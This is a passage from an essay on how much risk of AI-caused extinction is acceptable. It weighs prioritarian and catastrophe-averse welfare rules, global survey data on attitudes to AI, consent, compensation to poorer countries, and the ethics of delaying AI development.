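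Fleurbaey's rule, with a square root, gives the planner in the AI example a threshold of 23.8%, the same as priority by expected welfare. Extinction leaves everyone equally badly off, so it creates no inequality for the rule to penalise. A planner can therefore care a great deal about unequal outcomes without being unusually cautious about extinction. The threshold of 12.7% comes from the particular way ex post prioritarianism adds up welfare across people.

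The case for judging actual outcomes is stronger when a planner knows how a lottery will end but not who will lose. If a policy is certain to kill one person in a thousand, the planner knows that someone will die, even though each person sees only a small risk. The planner may then have good reason to overrule people who would all accept the gamble. This reason doesn't apply to extinction, because the planner knows no more than the people do about how the gamble will end.

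Adler, Hammitt and Treich compared the common rules in 2014, checking, among other things, whether each favours equal risks and whether it treats large disasters as especially bad. Rheinberger and Treich use some of those results to show that utilitarian planners and both standard kinds of prioritarian planner are neutral about large disasters. All three planners give the same score to a coin toss that kills either both of two people or neither as to a lottery that is certain to kill exactly one of them.

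### Whether many deaths at once are worse

Many people will think that this neutrality, which is also built into Jones's formula, is wrong. In 1980 Ralph Keeney, who studied decisions about public risks, formally described the opposite attitude, catastrophe aversion. It means preferring a smaller spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same.

Whether people prefer to share a risk or spread it depends on the situation. The American president and vice president don't fly together, because losing both would be especially bad for the country. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective. He thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's risk is the same either way, but flying together nearly removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

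Keeney also showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risk equally. Suppose one person is certain to die and another is certain to live. Giving each an independent 50% chance of dying is fairer, but it creates a one-in-four chance that both die. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, note that Keeney assumed independent risks, which limits how far his result applies to real catastrophes. An AI catastrophe as defined here would kill everyone together, so everyone already faces the same risk, and a planner can lower it without making it less equal.

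Suppose the planner and the developer both treat extinction as worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

| How bad extinction is | Developer | Planner, diffusion share 0.5 | Planner, diffusion share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as the deaths added together | 18.8% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Twice as bad | 10.4% | 7.5% | 13.5% |
| Ten times as bad | 2.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Everyone becomes more cautious, and the gap shrinks but does not reverse. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than eight billion separate deaths should want much less AI risk, but that view alone is no reason to think nations accept more risk than the planner would.

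The conclusion changes if the extra badness depends on how many deaths the decision-maker counts. Suppose every doubling of the number of deaths makes a disaster 2.2 times as bad. In the two-group example, the world has 25 times as many people as the developer country, so losing everyone would be about 39 times as bad as losing the developer's people alone. If the developer counts its own losses without extra weight, its threshold stays at 18.8%. With full diffusion, the planner's threshold falls from 23.7% to 16.7%, so the developer goes from being too cautious to accepting too much risk.

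Population no longer cancels out in this case, because adding foreigners makes each death count for more. The standard argument can then work even when foreigners share fully in AI's benefits. But it requires a government that worries about large numbers of deaths while ignoring all the foreign ones. If extinction is especially bad because it ends humanity, a government that cares mainly about its own citizens can recognise that too, and both thresholds fall together, as in the table.

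Catastrophe aversion also implies that how bad it is for a village in Peru to be destroyed depends on how many people have died in Japan, even if nothing in Japan affects the village. Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars consider this a serious problem.

Surveys offer surprisingly little support for catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed.

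A question's wording can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save no one. 72% preferred the certain option when the question described lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when it described the same results as deaths.

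People may choose the gamble because they dislike condemning anyone to certain death, or because they struggle to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. The kind of danger also seems to matter. A study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, while studies of road accidents found the opposite, which fits the idea that people especially dread disasters they can't control. AI may resemble nuclear power in this respect. But most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the largest disaster in any of them killed 200 million people, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge a risk to all of humanity.

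## What people outside the developer countries want, and whether it licenses the risk

The report so far has estimated how much AI risk would be good for people, without using what they have said about it. People can refuse a gamble that would benefit them, and the benefit alone doesn't entitle a foreign government to take the gamble on their behalf.

### Interests and wishes

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch. He adds in a footnote that they may not say so. Some will think AI is more dangerous than it is, or expect less from life after it. Some care about future generations. People also misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

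A planner should treat opposition based on a factual mistake differently from opposition based on values. Suppose a farmer in Bihar opposes advanced AI because he thinks it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, when the true figure is 2%. Better information might change his mind. If he opposes it because he wants his village to exist in 300 years, the calculation left out something he values, and his real risk threshold is lower than the calculated one. A planner can't tell which reason he has from a poll that records only his opposition.

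### What people say about AI

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 inside it. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The table shows some of the country results from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

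| Country | More excited | More concerned | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 5% | 30% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 32% | 5% | 43% |
| Kenya | 17% | 31% | 10% | 49% |
| South Africa | 18% | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 26% | 35% |

People in most of these poorer countries are much less worried than Americans but only slightly more excited. Excitement was more common than concern in only two of the 25 countries, South Korea and Israel, and both are rich. Many people in the poorer countries also gave no opinion. In India, more people declined to answer than said they were mainly concerned or mainly excited.

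A larger survey found much more enthusiasm. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The same team's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and that 50% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 38%. The researchers suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies more, relative to what they already have.

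That explanation fits the argument that poorer countries have more to gain, but the KPMG survey was conducted online, which excludes many people in poor countries. It found that 80% of people in emerging economies use AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Microsoft's estimates reverse that order, with only about 15% of working-age people in the Global South using generative AI. The definitions and lists of countries differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap. More likely, the online survey reached people who were much more connected than their neighbours.

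Surveying people only online would make poorer countries look keener on AI than they are. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Gillespie and colleagues say the differences they found between countries hold after controlling for age and education, but these controls can't recover the views of people who couldn't take the survey. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil, so its results are a better guide to those countries.

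Indonesia shows how much the choice of survey can matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Pew, KPMG and the Ipsos AI Monitor among others, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI. Yet in Pew's survey, Indonesians were more than twice as likely to be mainly concerned as mainly excited. The surveys differ in both their questions and their samples. A person can expect a technology to do more good than harm and still feel more worried than excited about it.

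### Everyday AI or dangerous AI

Pew's interviewers described AI as something that learns tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. KPMG asked each respondent about one of four things: generative AI, AI for diagnosing patients, AI for hiring, or AI in general. Neither survey's wording would bring to mind a system that could kill everyone, so a Nigerian's trust in a chatbot for homework doesn't show whether she would accept a 5% chance of extinction.

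People can also be optimistic about AI without being willing to accept a high risk from it. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were more likely than others to think existing regulation and safeguards are adequate. If that is why they are optimistic, they might turn against AI on learning that it wasn't safe. Across all the countries surveyed, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, and clear majorities in every country supported international law on it.

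The closest thing to a survey of acceptable risk comes from Australia. UQ News (2026), from the University of Queensland, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Across 8.2 billion people, that is a yearly chance of death of about one in 55 million. Treated as a yearly chance of extinction, it would be hundreds of times smaller than even the seven in a million that Growiec and Prettner calculated for their cautious planner. The other thresholds here are mostly several per cent.

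I wouldn't take that as Australians' threshold for acceptable risk, because most people would like nearly everything to be as safe as flying. The result shows how much safety they expect, but not how much income or how many years of life they would give up to get it. Australia is also rich, so its answers reveal little about what people in Chad or Bangladesh want.

A useful survey would describe a definite gain, such as 20 more years of healthy life, and ask for the highest chance of everyone dying that the respondent would accept in return. It would have to ask separately about the respondent's own death, to show how much people care about humanity's survival beyond their own. It would also need to check that people answer differently for a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk, since many surveys about much smaller risks fail that test.

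### What governments have asked for

Governments outside the developer countries have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy treats AI largely as a means of development. That year, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal to help developing countries build their AI capacity. At their 2025 summit, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for fair access to AI and a central role for the United Nations in governing it. India made wider access to AI resources one of the themes of the AI Impact Summit it hosted in February 2026.

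A country can want today's models at a low price and still want companies to be slow in building more dangerous ones, so these statements don't necessarily show support for faster development. The governments also don't say there what chance of extinction they would accept.

People outside the developer countries are clearer about who should decide. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Because it is a forum for discussion, other countries can express their views there but cannot block what American or Chinese companies build.

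Some people might be content to let the developer countries decide how much AI risk to accept. In Pew's survey, 79% of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 79% trusted China, while 46% trusted Nigeria. Kenyans also trusted both more than their own government. But 89% of Indians trusted India, compared with 64% for the United States and 27% for China, and in Mexico and Turkey fewer than a quarter trusted the United States. Even the Nigerian result does not give the developer countries permission to run a large risk, because people who trust a country to regulate AI effectively may be trusting it to prevent such a risk.

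### Why a good gamble still needs permission

In the two-group example with full diffusion, a 15% risk of catastrophe is a good gamble for everyone. But if the developer country launches without asking people elsewhere, they can still complain that they should have had a say in a decision about their lives.

Bostrom compares AI to a risky operation. A surgeon who is sure an operation would help still needs the patient's consent, and must stop if a competent patient refuses. With AI, eight billion patients would all undergo the same operation, so it can't be limited to those who agree.

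Requiring unanimous consent would be too strict, though, because one person could then block any technology that endangers strangers, including aeroplanes, which occasionally crash onto people who have never flown. Most people accept that risk because it is tiny and because they benefit from air travel, even if only through airmail. Neither reason clearly applies to advanced AI, because a 15% risk is not tiny and the benefits may not spread widely.

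The complaint is strongest for people who would gain nothing, such as the poorest group in the three-group example, because the total of everyone else's gains gives them no reason to agree to the risk.

### Compensation before and after

A policy passes the compensation test if the winners could cover the losers' losses and still be better off. Sen objected that this doesn't help losers who are never paid, so it matters whether the developer country could actually pay.

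Countries can be compensated after ordinary cross-border damage. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay compensation and imposed controls on the smelter, which kept operating. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to compensate, so the prospect of paying damages can't deter a developer.

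The developer country therefore has to make its offer beforehand. The next table uses the three-group example to show what would make the poorest group as well off in expectation as it would be without AI. The required rise in log consumption is u × p/(1 − p), where p is the risk and u is a person's current welfare, which is about 3 in the poorest group.

| Risk of catastrophe | Rise in consumption the poorest need | Total cost, as a share of the developer's gain from AI | Total cost, as a share of the developer's present consumption |
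|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 40% | 7% | 20% |
| 15% | 70% | 12% | 35% |

In every row, the developer's people could pay the full amount and still expect to be better off than without AI, so the policy passes the test. They could pay out of the proceeds if AI succeeds, since money is no use to anyone if it fails. But that is a promise to share benefits, which the developer has little reason to keep. Paying in advance avoids this problem, but the money must come out of present income. Rich countries now give well under 1% of their income in aid, so even the 9% in the first row looks politically unrealistic.

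The bill is fairly small because poor people would accept less money for the same risk. If the average American consumes $40,000 a year, someone in the poorest group consumes $2,000. By this calculation, about $340 a year would make up for a 5% chance of death for that person, whereas an American would need about $14,900. Accepting $340 would be reasonable for the poor person, because it would do a great deal for someone with so little. But a developer that buys permission at this price is profiting from the poverty that makes it cheap. Children can't agree to such a deal, and some adults would refuse it at any price.

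### People who die waiting

A few countries would also be imposing a delay on everyone else. If advanced AI could have saved many of the people who die during a delay, they have as much at stake as anyone. A cancer patient in Lagos didn't vote for an American pause, and she had no say in the September 2026 proposals to slow down, which came mainly from American companies. If a lack of consent rules out launching AI, it may seem to rule out delaying it too.

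The usual answer is that failing to help someone is different from harming them. Suppose a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure. Patients she would have saved die, but she has not wronged them, because they had no right to her work. By contrast, a factory owner whose fumes give people cancer has wronged them. On this view, a developer country that launches AI and kills everyone is like the factory owner, and one that holds back is like the scientist.

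I think this is right about a company that delays its own model, but the comparison with the scientist is weaker when somebody else enforces the delay. A gunman who keeps a surgeon out of the operating theatre has harmed the patient, even though he only prevented help. A law that stops willing companies from developing AI is somewhat similar, and a treaty that stopped India from building its own AI would be more so. Such restrictions have to be defended on the grounds that the development endangers other people. It would be right to stop a surgeon whose procedure might blow up the hospital, but only if the danger was serious, so the distinction between harming and failing to help can't replace an estimate of the risk.

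Most people who accept the distinction also think it has limits. Few would let a billion people die to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. A planner could allow for this by counting deaths among people who had no say as somewhat worse than an equal loss of benefits. Suppose the extra weight applies only to foreigners, because citizens of the developer country have a say through their elections. In the two-group example, the developer's threshold stays at 18.8%, and the planner's changes as follows.

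| Weight on deaths of people who had no say | Planner's threshold, diffusion share 0.5 | Planner's threshold, diffusion share 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| 1.37 | 10.7% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13.8% |

With full diffusion, the developer is too cautious if there is no extra weight, but accepts too much risk once the weight passes about 1.37. The standard argument can then hold even when foreigners share fully in the benefits, because they bear the danger without a vote.

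The result depends on Americans having had a say. Half of them are more concerned than excited about AI, 47% have little or no trust in their country to regulate it, and they have never voted on what chance of extinction to accept. If they have not consented either, they have the same complaint as everyone else, and the extra weight applies to everyone's death. A weight of 2 then has the same effect as treating extinction as twice as bad, and with full diffusion the developer country is again more cautious than the planner.
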